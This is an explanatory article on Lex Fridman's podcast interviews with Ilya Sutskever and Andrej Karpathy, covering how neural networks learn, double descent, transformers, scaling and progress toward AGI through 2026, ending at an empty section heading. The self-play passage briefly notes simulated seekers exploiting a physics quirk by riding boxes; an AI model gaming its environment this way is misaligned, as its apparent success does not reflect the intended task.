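# Lex Fridman's interviews with Ilya Sutskever (2020) and Andrej Karpathy (2022) on deep learning

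## What are the two interviews, and what does a listener need to know first?

Lex Fridman is a computer scientist who has done research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and hosts a podcast of long interviews. His interviews with Ilya Sutskever in 2020 and Andrej Karpathy in 2022 deal largely with deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that trains neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training means using data to set those numbers. Both guests had worked on such networks for about a decade when Fridman interviewed them, and both were on the founding team of OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT.

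Sutskever first became widely known through AlexNet, a neural network that sorted photographs into a thousand categories. He wrote the 2012 paper on it with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton while he was a doctoral student in Toronto. In that year's ImageNet contest, which allowed five guesses per picture, AlexNet missed the right label for 15.3 per cent of pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. According to The Robot Brains Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever explains the origins of deep learning*, he also showed, at Google, that neural networks translate between languages unexpectedly well. He helped to found OpenAI in late 2015 and was its chief scientist when he spoke to Fridman. Much of their conversation is about GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced in 2019. GPT-2 is a language model, a network that learns to predict the next word of a text, and is based on the transformer, a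 network design from 2017.

Karpathy also came to deep learning through computer vision. He took his doctorate at Stanford under Fei-Fei Li, who had led the creation of the ImageNet collection. According to a forum post about his interview, *Andrej Karpathy on Artificial Intelligence, Tesla Self-Driving, Language Models*, he created and taught Stanford's first course on deep learning. He joined OpenAI as a research scientist in 2015 and left in 2017 for Tesla, where he ran the vision side of Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He told Fridman that when he arrived, he found two people training networks on a workstation by their legs. Tesla had previously bought its computer vision from Mobileye and had to build its own. By July 2022, when he announced that he was leaving, he had a large team, a computing cluster and an organisation for labelling data, and he spent most of his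 days in meetings. He wanted to do technical work again, and to learn and teach.

### When the conversations took place, and what they cover

Fridman published *Ilya Sutskever*, episode 94 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, on 8 May 2020, but he had recorded it some months earlier. He says at the start that they spoke before the outbreak of the pandemic, and about half an hour in, Sutskever mentions what "our systems of January 2020" cannot yet do. Fridman also says he has just talked to a Stalin historian, evidently Stephen Kotkin, the guest of episode 63.

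OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 appeared on 28 May 2020, twenty days after Sutskever's episode, and described a model with 175 billion adjustable numbers, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 had. Sutskever therefore uses GPT-2 as his example when he talks about language models in the interview. As OpenAI's chief scientist, he may well have known how work on GPT-3 was going, so his confidence in larger models may not have been purely a forecast.

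Lex Fridman released his interview with Andrej Karpathy, episode 333 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, on 29 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Fridman gives no recording date, but Karpathy talks about trying Whisper, a speech-recognition network that OpenAI had released on 21 September, so they must have recorded the interview in the five or six weeks before publication. Language models already excited people in the field, as Karpathy says, but most of the public had never used one.

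The Sutskever episode lasts about an hour and 37 minutes and stays close to its subject. The outline on the Lex Fridman Podcast site starts with AlexNet, then moves to how networks learn, why deep learning has succeeded, whether language or vision is harder, and a puzzle about network size called deep double descent. The next topics are reasoning, memory, language models, GPT-2, and how to release powerful systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as capable as a human across most intellectual tasks, comes up at 1:13:41 and takes up most of the last quarter. The final five minutes are about the meaning of life.

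Karpathy's episode is more than twice as long, at 3 hours and 33 minutes in the audio version, and it wanders. After five minutes on neural networks, he and Fridman move to biology, aliens and the universe, and they return to AI only after more than half an hour, starting with transformers and language models. They then discuss internet bots, Google's chatbot LaMDA and "Software 2.0", Karpathy's name for programs whose behaviour comes from training instead of hand-written code. They next spend about forty minutes on Tesla, covering data labelling, cameras, self-driving, Elon Musk, Karpathy's departure and the humanoid robot Optimus. A chapter of about thirteen minutes on AGI comes late in the episode, between advice for beginners and a chat about films.

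The podcast changed between the two interviews. In May 2020 Fridman still introduced it as the Artificial Intelligence Podcast, and most of its guests were researchers. By late 2022 he had also interviewed wrestlers, a rabbi and Mark Zuckerberg. This change probably explains some of the difference in range between the two conversations, though Karpathy talked readily about aliens and said the question had preoccupied him lately.

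Both guests have changed employers since. In November 2023 Sutskever took part in the OpenAI board's vote to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. He left the company in 2024 and that June founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Gross left in June 2025, and Sutskever is now chief executive, according to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). SSI had no product in July 2026, when the chipmaker Nvidia took a stake in it. The investment should let SSI increase its computing power tenfold within a year, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. In September Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder*, still placed him at SSI. Karpathy returned to OpenAI in 2023 and left again in 2024 to start an education company, Eureka Labs. In May 2026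 he joined Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to set up a team that uses Claude to speed up research on training its successors. Rumours in July that he had already quit were false; 杨 (2026), in *卡帕西辟谣*, quotes his denial.

### The transcripts

Anyone quoting the Sutskever interview will probably use a transcript that Karpathy made. *Lexicap* explains that he downloaded the audio of Fridman's episodes and ran it through Whisper. In his own interview, Karpathy says he was surprised that this worked so well. It does work well, and a machine transcript of his episode is also online. But nobody seems to have corrected either transcript, and some of the mistakes change the meaning.

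The transcripts' errors in technical terms are more likely to mislead a reader than their misspelled names. The Sutskever transcript spells its guest "Sotskever", "Satsgever" and "Setskever", and a reader will soon guess that "Vlad and Ravapnik" is the statistician Vladimir Vapnik. But Sutskever also describes spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a rule by which brain cells strengthen or weaken their connections according to the timing of their signals, and this appears in the transcript as "spike time independent plasticity", which means the opposite. In another passage he worries that GPT-2 might reduce "the cost of this information", when he almost certainly said "disinformation". GPT-2's training text came from web pages linked on Reddit "with more than three outputs", which should be "upvotes". In the Karpathy transcript, the "binomial probes" that alien civilisations ought to be sending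 out are von Neumann probes, hypothetical spacecraft that build copies of themselves.

Neither text marks who is speaking, which can mislead a reader more than a wrong word. "There's wisdom and knowledge in the knobs" sounds like Karpathy, but the next sentence suggests that Fridman said it. When Karpathy explains why he left Tesla, someone adds a remark about refocusing on AGI, and it is hard to tell from the text whether this is Karpathy's plan or Fridman's suggestion. It is best to check important sentences against the recording. Everything in the Karpathy episode comes about four minutes and 45 seconds later in the audio version than in the video.

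The speakers also make slips, so even an accurate transcript contains errors. Sutskever says GPT-2 was trained on about 40 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). OpenAI's 2019 paper gives 40 gigabytes of text, which is roughly 10 billion tokens.

### How a network learns

Karpathy opens his interview by describing a neural network as a fairly simple mathematical expression. It multiplies its inputs by a set of numbers, adds up the results, and applies a simple operation, then repeats these steps in each layer. Without that operation, the layers would reduce to one straight-line formula. The numbers the network multiplies by are called weights, or parameters. Karpathy calls them knobs, and the goal is to find a setting that makes the network do what its makers want.

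A network with only two weights can show how the search works. Suppose it must predict the next word, and the training text contains "the cat sat". The input *x* is 1 when the preceding words are "the cat". The first layer multiplies *x* by a weight *w₁* and replaces any negative result with zero, which gives *h*. The second layer multiplies *h* by a weight *w₂* to give the output *y*, which is the network's confidence that the next word is "sat", where 1 means full confidence. The weights start at arbitrary values, say *w₁* = 0.5 and *w₂* = 0.4. Since *x* is 1, *h* = 0.5 and *y* = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. This is a poor prediction, because the next word is "sat", so *y* should be 1.

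To improve on this result, the programmer needs a number for how poor it is, which the cost function provides. Sutskever defines a cost function as a way of measuring the performance of the system and calls it "the big idea" in training. A common choice is the square of the error, (1 − *y*)², which here is 0.8² = 0.64. The goal of training is to reduce this number.

Backpropagation is the method of working out which way to turn each knob, and it starts from the cost and goes backwards through the layers:

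- A small rise in *y* changes the cost at a rate of −2(1 − *y*) = −1.6, so a higher *y* means a lower cost.
- A rise in *w₂* lifts *y* at a rate of *h* = 0.5. Its effect on the cost is therefore −1.6 × 0.5 = −0.8.
- A rise in *w₁* lifts *h* at a rate of *x* = 1, and *h* lifts *y* at a rate of *w₂* = 0.4. The effect on the cost is −1.6 × 0.4 × 1 = −0.64.

Both rates are negative, so both weights should go up, and *w₂* should go up a little more than *w₁*. If each moves by a tenth of its rate, *w₂* becomes 0.48 and *w₁* becomes 0.564. The output rises to 0.27 and the cost falls to 0.53. The procedure then repeats from the new weights. Researchers call these repeated downhill steps gradient descent.

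| Updates made | *w₁* | *w₂* | Output *y* | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.002 |

Ten updates teach this network one fact by rote, which isn't useful. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights, and the same weights must work for every passage in its training text. The word after "cats" could also be "sleep" or "run", so a real language model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Its loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the word that actually came next, so a probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61, and one of 0.9 gives a loss of only 0.11. The updates otherwise use the same kind of arithmetic.

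Next-word prediction has a practical advantage over supervised learning, the method used to train AlexNet. People had to label every photograph by hand before AlexNet could learn from it, but text needs no labelling because the next word is already there. Once trained, the model can also do more than finish sentences. In Karpathy's example, a user types the beginning of a mathematical problem, the network continues with what would probably follow on the internet, and very often the continuation looks like a correct solution.

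Reinforcement learning is for cases where the training data doesn't supply the right answer. The system acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts its weights so that actions that led to rewards become more likely. The two-knob network could learn this way if it picked a word and a person scored the choice. Sutskever names several things that make reinforcement learning harder. The system has to explore, since it never learns the value of an action it has not tried. The feedback is noisier, so each update is less reliable. The system's actions also change what it sees next, whereas a collection of photographs stays the same however a network responds to it. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, the system improves by competing against copies of itself or similar opponents. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned Go this way.

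Even so, Sutskever thought the differences were fairly small. He points out in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that both can use the same network and the same method of computing the updates. He expected the two kinds of training to merge at some point into "one big black box" that works out what to do with whatever people put into it.

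## Why did Sutskever and Karpathy think large neural networks work?

Sutskever reached his view before AlexNet existed, partly through a rough calculation about the brain. A person can recognise an object in about a tenth of a second, and in that time each neuron fires only about ten times. The brain must therefore recognise the object in about ten sequential steps. A ten-layer network also takes ten sequential steps, so with the right weights it should be able to do the same.

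That left the problem of finding the weights. In 2010 James Martens, then also at Toronto, trained a ten-layer network without first preparing the layers one at a time, as researchers usually did. Sutskever told Fridman that this result convinced him. He reasoned that if people could train a deep network, and a deep network could do what the brain does in a tenth of a second, then a big one trained on enough labelled examples had to succeed.

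The calculation is loose because it assumes that an artificial neuron does about as much in one step as a real one. In 2021, Beniaguev, Segev and London found that they needed a network of five to eight layers to imitate a single cortical neuron. Whatever the reason, though, the estimate of the depth needed was about right, since AlexNet had only eight layers of trained weights.

Sutskever's main doubt in 2011 was whether he would have enough computing power, and Krizhevsky's very fast code for graphics chips (GPUs) removed it. Sutskever says the ideas were all there, but the field had lacked labelled data, computing power and the conviction that combining them would work. Conviction is an odd item on the list, since researchers with rival methods also had plenty of it. He also says it was rational for sceptics to ignore neural networks until a hard test such as ImageNet settled the argument,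 because the networks were not the best method for pretty much anything at the time.

Karpathy is much warier than Sutskever of comparing neural networks to the brain. He told Fridman that he thinks of a trained network as a "complicated alien artifact" because it is trained to compress a huge amount of data, whereas brains evolved through a long contest among creatures trying to survive and reproduce. He does accept that brains probably contain something that predicts, and he describes his own talking as "GPT-like".

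The two men disagree less than this suggests. Sutskever uses the brain as evidence that a solution exists, but he too says that very few analogies with it have helped. He doubts, for example, that artificial networks need the brain's electrical spikes. Karpathy's warning is about what people may infer about the inside of a trained network. He explains why networks work without mentioning the brain. He says that researchers are fairly good at optimising them, and that a hard enough problem forces the networks into interesting solutions.

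### Why extra weights need not ruin the result

In 2011, statistical theory gave Sutskever some reassurance and some reason to worry. A model overfits when it learns accidental details of its training examples along with the real pattern, and then does badly on new examples. He relied on the theory that a model with more training examples than weights won't overfit. AlexNet didn't meet that condition, because it had about 60 million weights and only 1.2 million training photographs. Sutskever says he expected to deal with this by adding altered copies of the photographs. In 2020 he called the theory "very incomplete".

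*Deep Double Descent*, a December 2019 paper by Preetum Nakkiran, Sutskever and others, examines networks that have too many weights for that theory. As networks get larger while the data stays fixed, their performance on new examples improves at first, then worsens until about the size where the network can just fit every training example perfectly. Beyond that size, it improves again. The dip in performance almost disappears with early stopping, which means ending the training as soon as results on a separate set of examples begin to decline.

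Sutskever explains this by pretending that the network is linear, so the effect can be calculated. Suppose there are *n* = 100 training examples, each with *d* random Gaussian features, and the model has one weight per feature. The target values include noise with a variance of 1. Least-squares fitting finds the weights that minimise the squared error. If several sets of weights fit perfectly, it uses the one with the smallest norm. On new examples, the noise in the training targets then adds an average squared error of *d*/(*n* − *d* − 1) when *d* is below *n* − 1, and *n*/(*d* − *n* − 1) when *d* is above *n* + 1.

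| Features *d* | Calculation | Error due to noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50/49 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 90/9 | 10 |
| 110 | 100/9 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 100/899 | 0.11 |

A single training example shows why. With one feature *x*, the fitted weight is the target divided by *x*, so noise of size *e* in the target changes the weight by *e*/*x*. If *x* is close to zero, this error is large. With a hundred features, the noise changes the smallest weights that fit the example by *e* divided by the length of the feature vector. That length is about 10, because the squares of the features average 1 and add up to about 100. It is very unlikely to be near zero, so the noise does little harm.

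The table also shows that Sutskever's old rule needs a wide margin. Ninety weights and 100 examples satisfy it, yet noise adds ten times as much error as it does with fifty weights. Later in the interview he says "a lot more data than parameters", which is safer. The formula also explains Fridman's remark that more data can hurt. With 110 features, going from 50 examples to 100 raises the error due to noise from 0.85 to 11.

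Hastie, Montanari, Rosset and Tibshirani derived the same curve in 2019 for large *n* and *d*, but their analysis includes a second term, the bias, which the table leaves out. When there are more weights than examples, the smallest weights that fit will miss part of the true pattern. If that pattern is spread evenly over the features, the share missed is 1 − *n*/*d*, or 9 per cent at 110 features and 90 per cent at 1,000. The largest model in the table is little affected by the noise partly because it also captures little of the pattern. Double descent explains why a huge network need not fail, but the network will do well only if its extra weights also help it represent the pattern.

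It probably matters less for language models than for AlexNet. GPT-2 had several tokens of training text for every weight, and OpenAI reported in its paper that even the largest version underfitted that text.

### Short programs and large circuits

Sutskever has a more general argument for why fitting data leads to good predictions. He says that if someone could find the shortest program that outputs all their data, they could use it to make the best possible predictions. For example, if the data is a million digits that repeat 01, a program that lists every digit is a million digits long and doesn't help predict the next one. The program "repeat 01" is far shorter and also gives the next digit. A program can be much shorter than its data only if it uses a regularity in the data, and regularities make prediction possible.

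He says that mathematicians can prove this, which is nearly right. The best-known theorem, by Ray Solomonoff, is about a weighted average of the predictions of all programs that fit the data, with more weight on shorter programs. Mathematicians have also proved that no method can find the shortest program for every set of data. Such a method would have to rule out every shorter candidate, but some of those run forever, and no method can always tell which ones.

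Sutskever considers neural networks the next best thing that works in practice. He used to describe training as a search for small circuits, meaning fixed sequences of simple operations. By 2020, with double descent in mind, he preferred to describe it as a search for a large circuit whose weights contain little information. Even a large number of weights can contain little information. For example, one short sentence can describe a million weights that all equal 0.5. He thinks of training as slowly transferring information from the data to the weights, and he thinks the amount transferred is small, which would explain why networks work on new examples.

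He offers this as his best guess, and there is evidence against a strong version of it. In December 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training text word for word, so the weights do store a good deal of detail. But the model's 1.5 billion weights take up about 6 gigabytes at 32 bits each, and the training text took up 40 gigabytes, so the model cannot have stored most of the text word for word.

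Researchers still use the idea of compression to describe how models are trained. With a suitable code, a word that a model gives a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and a word given one in a thousand takes about ten, so a model that predicts text better also compresses it better. Jakub Pachocki, who now holds Sutskever's old job as chief scientist of OpenAI, describes the training behind modern AI in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as "training a compressor", or equivalently a predictor. The team that trained GPT-4.5 also thought of its work as compression, and a summary hosted by Weights & Biases connects this with Solomonoff's shortest program.

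Karpathy also treats training as a way of finding programs, but from an engineer's point of view. In his essay *Software 2.0* (2017), he argued that neural networks were changing how people program computers. The programmer collects examples and chooses a cost function and a rough network design. Training then finds the weights, which are the finished program.

Karpathy's main example is the history of computer vision. In the 1980s, researchers tried to write out the steps for spotting a dog, beginning with corners and lines. Later they wrote code to measure small patterns in an image and trained only the last step, which decided between cat and dog. Eventually they let the network learn the patterns as well because, he says, people are not very good at designing them.

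Tesla's Autopilot also came to rely more on neural networks and less on hand-written code while Karpathy worked there. At first, small networks detected things such as traffic lights in single images, and a lot of hand-written C++ code combined the results from eight cameras. The team then gave one network all eight images and had it predict positions in three dimensions. Next they gave it video so it could also track objects over time. Each step replaced code that the engineers didn't trust themselves to write well.

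Programming then becomes mostly work on data, and Karpathy says the datasets must be large, accurate and varied. At Tesla, he built up a team of about a thousand people to label the data. He describes how engineers get a good program out of training, but assumes that the program will work on roads that weren't in its training data. Sutskever uses his argument about information to try to explain why a trained network should work on new data.

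### Why the transformer succeeded

Both men put practical limits on what counts as a good network. Sutskever calls training the pillar that everything else must fit around. He says the shortest program would be useful, but nobody can find it, so researchers use networks they can train. The transformer meets that requirement unusually well, and both men explain its success in similar ways.

Its best-known part is attention, which lets each word in a text draw on information from other words. Karpathy describes it as a kind of message passing. Each word has a list of numbers, which the network uses to compute what information the word needs and what information it can provide. When what one word needs matches what another can provide, information passes from the second to the first. In "the cat slept because it was tired", the list for "it" can pick up information from "cat" this way.

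Sutskever says attention is key to the transformer's success but doesn't fully explain it, since attention had already existed for a few years. He also credits the design for running very fast on GPUs and not being recurrent. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a running summary, so backpropagation through a 1,000-word text takes 1,000 steps. The largest GPT-2 handles about the same length of text in 48 layers and, during training, processes all the words at once. Backpropagation therefore goes through fewer steps, and the GPU stays busy.

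Karpathy's list is similar: the transformer can express many kinds of computation, it is easy to optimise, and it suits the hardware. He says more than Sutskever about ease of optimisation, and gives much of the credit for it to residual connections. With these, each layer computes a correction and adds it to its input rather than replacing the input, so the output is *x* + *f*(*x*).

The addition matters because backpropagation multiplies the rates of change of successive layers. If each of twenty layers has a rate of 0.5, the signal that reaches the first layer is 0.5²⁰ times the original, or about a millionth of it, and the layer hardly learns. With a residual connection, the rate for each layer is 1 plus the rate of *f*. If *f* is small at the start of training, the signal reaches the first layer almost unchanged.

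Karpathy compares training the network to writing a function of about twenty lines of code. At first the layers contribute nothing, so the function is effectively empty. Training makes the first line useful, then the second, and so on, turning a short, approximate algorithm into a longer and better one. He presents this as an intuition, and it simplifies a little, because GPT-2's layers begin with small random contributions and training updates all of them from the start.

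Karpathy twice dates the transformer to 2016, but *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced it, came out in June 2017. He is right that the design had changed little by 2022. He also describes one design taking over text, images, speech and video. Sutskever had called this possible in 2020 but would not predict it, because the networks then used for images were so efficient. He did think some form of recurrence would very likely return.

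### From predicting words to learning meaning

Both men thought that a good network design only partly explained what language models could do. They also had to explain why a task as simple as predicting the next word should teach a model anything about the world. Sutskever answered that a model learns the easy patterns first and then runs out of them. It begins with the spaces between words, then picks up common words, spelling and grammar. Once it is good at all of these, it can only predict better by learning what the text means.

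A model that had learned only grammar would probably predict a noun or an adjective after "The cook tasted the soup, pulled a face and reached for the". It might spread its probability over a thousand words and give "salt" 0.001, for a loss of 6.9. A model that had also learned something about soup might give "salt" 0.4, for a loss of 0.9. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so it favours weights that capture facts about soup.

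This is also a reason to make networks large. Spelling and grammar help predict almost every word, while knowing about soup helps in few sentences, so a small network will use its limited weights for grammar. Karpathy similarly says that a model trained on the whole internet is working on chemistry, physics and human nature at once. Older language models counted which word most often followed the previous two, and could not have learned much about any of these subjects.

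Sutskever's evidence is a 2017 experiment with Alec Radford and Rafal Jozefowicz. They trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without labelling which reviews were favourable. Sutskever says that with 500 cells the network did not capture sentiment, but with 4,000 cells one of them tracked whether the reviewer was happy. That cell alone could sort film reviews from another website into positive and negative with about 92 per cent accuracy. When the researchers fixed the cell's value, the network wrote positive or negative reviews to match.

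The experiment is good evidence that prediction can teach a network something about meaning without labels. It is weaker evidence about language in general, because whether the writer is happy affects most of the words in a review, and few facts about the world would help a model predict so many words. Sutskever claims only "partial semantic understanding" for the models of 2020. Karpathy says in 2022 that GPT models do "some understanding" in their weights, because they could not predict so well without it.

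### The case for scaling since the interviews

If larger networks learn more meaning, it makes sense to keep enlarging them. Fridman asked Sutskever whether bigger would continue to be better for language, and Sutskever said "Probably". In January 2020, about when they spoke, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published measurements that supported him. As the podcast CoRecursive explains, they found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in computing power, data and the number of weights. The exponent for computing power was about 0.05, so each further 11 per cent reduction in loss takes about ten times as much computing power.

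Sutskever later became more doubtful about scaling. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he said that pretraining as people knew it would end. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text. He pointed out that computing power keeps growing, but there is only one internet to supply that text. In November 2025, he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, with bigger computers. He did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

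A year later, in Pachocki's post, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that this is the loss from the soup example, averaged over all the tokens. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). This means the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the models gave the correct token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then to 47.

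Most of that improvement is recent. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except in GPT-4.5. Sutskever's remarks of 2024 and 2025 therefore fit that period fairly well, but pretraining had not reached its end, since the loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3.

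Models also got much better during the flat years, mainly through reinforcement learning after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, notes that pretraining loss leaves out this second stage entirely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also includes Anthropic's own loss curve, which falls over time as well.

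The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sharp bend in OpenAI's curve comes from the way OpenAI measured the loss, and OpenAI admits that the set of test code is small. *Don't Worry About the Vase* considers this explanation unlikely. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) accepts the bend but thinks OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it fixed the problem, it applied two years of research all at once. This seems plausible to me as an account of one company, and it would make the rate since February a poor guide to later years.

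On that account, the improvement came from both research and larger training runs, so it is hard to tell whether it supports or contradicts what Sutskever said in 2025. A plot of loss against the computing power used for each model would help separate the effect of research from that of larger runs. Raschka has asked for one, but OpenAI's published chart shows only dates.

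## What did they think AGI still needed, and what has happened since?

Fridman asked both men whether neural networks can reason. Karpathy said in 2022 that they already did. He counted a network as reasoning if it gave correct answers in new settings and wasn't just looking them up. Sutskever used a stricter standard in 2020, but he began by asking why networks shouldn't be able to reason.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Sutskever gave two examples to show that neural networks can reason. The first was AlphaZero's network, which he said plays Go better than 99.9 per cent of people even without search, the part of the program that looks ahead at possible moves. Fridman, who thought of reasoning as working through possibilities step by step, accepted that the network does something similar in one narrow setting, but asked about reasoning "off the board". Sutskever's second example was human beings.

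The Go example shows that a single pass through a network can do work that people would call reasoning. DeepMind's results for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, also show how much search adds. The network alone had a rating of about 3,050 and the full program about 5,200, which means the network alone would win roughly one game in 200,000 against the full program. The network had also learned by imitating moves that search had chosen, so search did some of the reasoning during training.

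The human example shows that a brain can reason, but not that artificial networks are similar enough to brains to do the same, or that training can find the right weights with a practical amount of data. Fridman suggested that the brain might be much more complicated than people think. Sutskever replied that progress would then stall at some point, which he thought unlikely.

He also said that a network solves its task in the easiest way possible, so it won't learn to reason unless the task requires it. For example, a network that only ever multiplies one-digit numbers can memorise all 100 products. There are about 810 billion pairs of six-digit numbers, so it has to learn a method to do well on those. This is sensible, but it also lets Sutskever blame any failure to reason on the task.

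Sutskever expected networks that reasoned well to look much like those of 2020, perhaps "a little bit more recurrent" and a little deeper. This was a good guess. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 (2025) are still transformers, but they write out their intermediate reasoning before they answer. Each word they write becomes part of the input for the next, so they can perform far more computations in sequence than they have layers.

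### Theorems and code

Fridman asked Sutskever what would impress him, and he named really good code, proofs of really hard theorems, and unexpected solutions to open-ended problems. He said that if a system proved a theorem nobody had proved before, it would be hard to argue that the system doesn't reason.

A problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946 makes a good test case. He asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a 10-by-10 grid with neighbouring points one unit apart, 180 pairs qualify. If neighbours are a fifth of a unit apart instead, two points are one unit apart when they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps apart in one direction and four in the other (because 3² + 4² = 5²). This gives 268 pairs.

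Erdős used larger grids of this kind to make the number of pairs grow slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number stays below *n*^(1+δ) once *n* is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this, so for some fixed δ above zero there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder.

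The model could not have looked up the answer, and most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. The result meets Sutskever's test for theorems and probably his test for unexpected solutions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

The evidence on code is nearly as strong. *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports that models went from low single digits to nearly full marks on SWE-bench in two years. This benchmark gives a model real software and a real bug report, then checks the repair with the project's own tests. The length of tasks models can complete has also grown, from about four minutes of a person's work for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. METR, which makes these measurements, usually credits a model with tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time.

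Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. That share doesn't measure the code's quality directly, but a company would be unlikely to let a model write nearly all its code if the code were bad. Engineers still direct and review much of the work. Sutskever had also guessed how this would come about. He told Fridman that nobody had yet got a computer to find programs really well, and that the right way was to train a deep network.

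### Strange mistakes and GDP

Another of Sutskever's tests is harder to pass. He said he would be impressed by a system that did an ordinary task, such as translation, without ever making a mistake that a person wouldn't make. He thought such mistakes caused much of the scepticism about deep learning. Fridman complained that people look for one strange failure and then decide the whole system is unintelligent.

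Driverless cars show why both men had a point. Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles of its own driverless trips and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. In November 2026, California barred its cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around the highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Few sober drivers would do that, so the cars fail Sutskever's test. But that would be a poor reason to prefer human drivers, who cause more injuries, even if their mistakes are more familiar.

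Language models also still make odd mistakes. Fridman wanted a network to know what it didn't know, and Sutskever agreed that such self-awareness would be useful. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest setting, guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4 per cent in October, so developers can fix at least part of the problem.

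Sutskever also thought people would start to be impressed once AI began to "move the needle on the GDP". ChatGPT impressed people well before that. Spending on AI has since become large enough to show up in the national accounts. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. But this figure measures what companies spend on data centres and software, much of it on imported equipment. Any effect on GDP from people using AI is harder to find.

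In his October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy argued that AGI would blend into the roughly 2 per cent annual growth of the past two and a half centuries. Computers and mobile phones changed a great deal without producing a visible jump in growth, because people adopted them gradually. If he is right, AI could transform the economy without meeting Sutskever's test.

### Self-play and its successor

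Sutskever said AGI would take deep learning "plus maybe another small idea". A moment later he made that "some ideas" and said self-play would be one of them. He liked self-play because it produces useful solutions that nobody expected, which the AI systems of 2020 didn't do routinely.

One of his examples was OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment. Simulated hiders learned to block doorways with boxes, and seekers learned to use ramps to climb over walls. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps before the seekers could reach them. Nobody programmed these tactics. Each side's improvement gave the other a new problem to solve. The seekers also learned to ride on top of boxes, which worked only because of a quirk in the simulated physics, so a surprising solution may not work in the real world.

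Fridman raised this limitation, and Sutskever answered with OpenAI's robot hand, which was trained entirely in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. The simulator kept changing friction, cube size and other conditions, so the network had to learn to adapt. It could then handle a real cube, even when the hand wore a rubber glove or was prodded with a stuffed giraffe, neither of which was part of its training. But it succeeded in only about 20 per cent of attempts from the hardest scrambles, and an ordinary program worked out which faces to turn. The hand is evidence for reinforcement learning in simulation rather than for self-play, since it had no opponent.

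The extra idea that mattered most after 2020 was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A language model makes many attempts at a math or coding problem, and a program checks each one. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right, so the average is 0.25. In a common version of the method, each right attempt counts as 0.75 better than average and each wrong one as 0.25 worse, and training makes the better attempts more likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

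In self-play, the opponent improves along with the system, so the difficulty adjusts automatically. With checkable tasks, developers have to supply problems that the model can solve some of the time. Sutskever was therefore right about reinforcement learning but put too much weight on competition. He told Patel in November 2025 that self-play as researchers had practised it was too narrow and useful mainly for skills such as negotiation and strategy.

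### Why World of Bits failed

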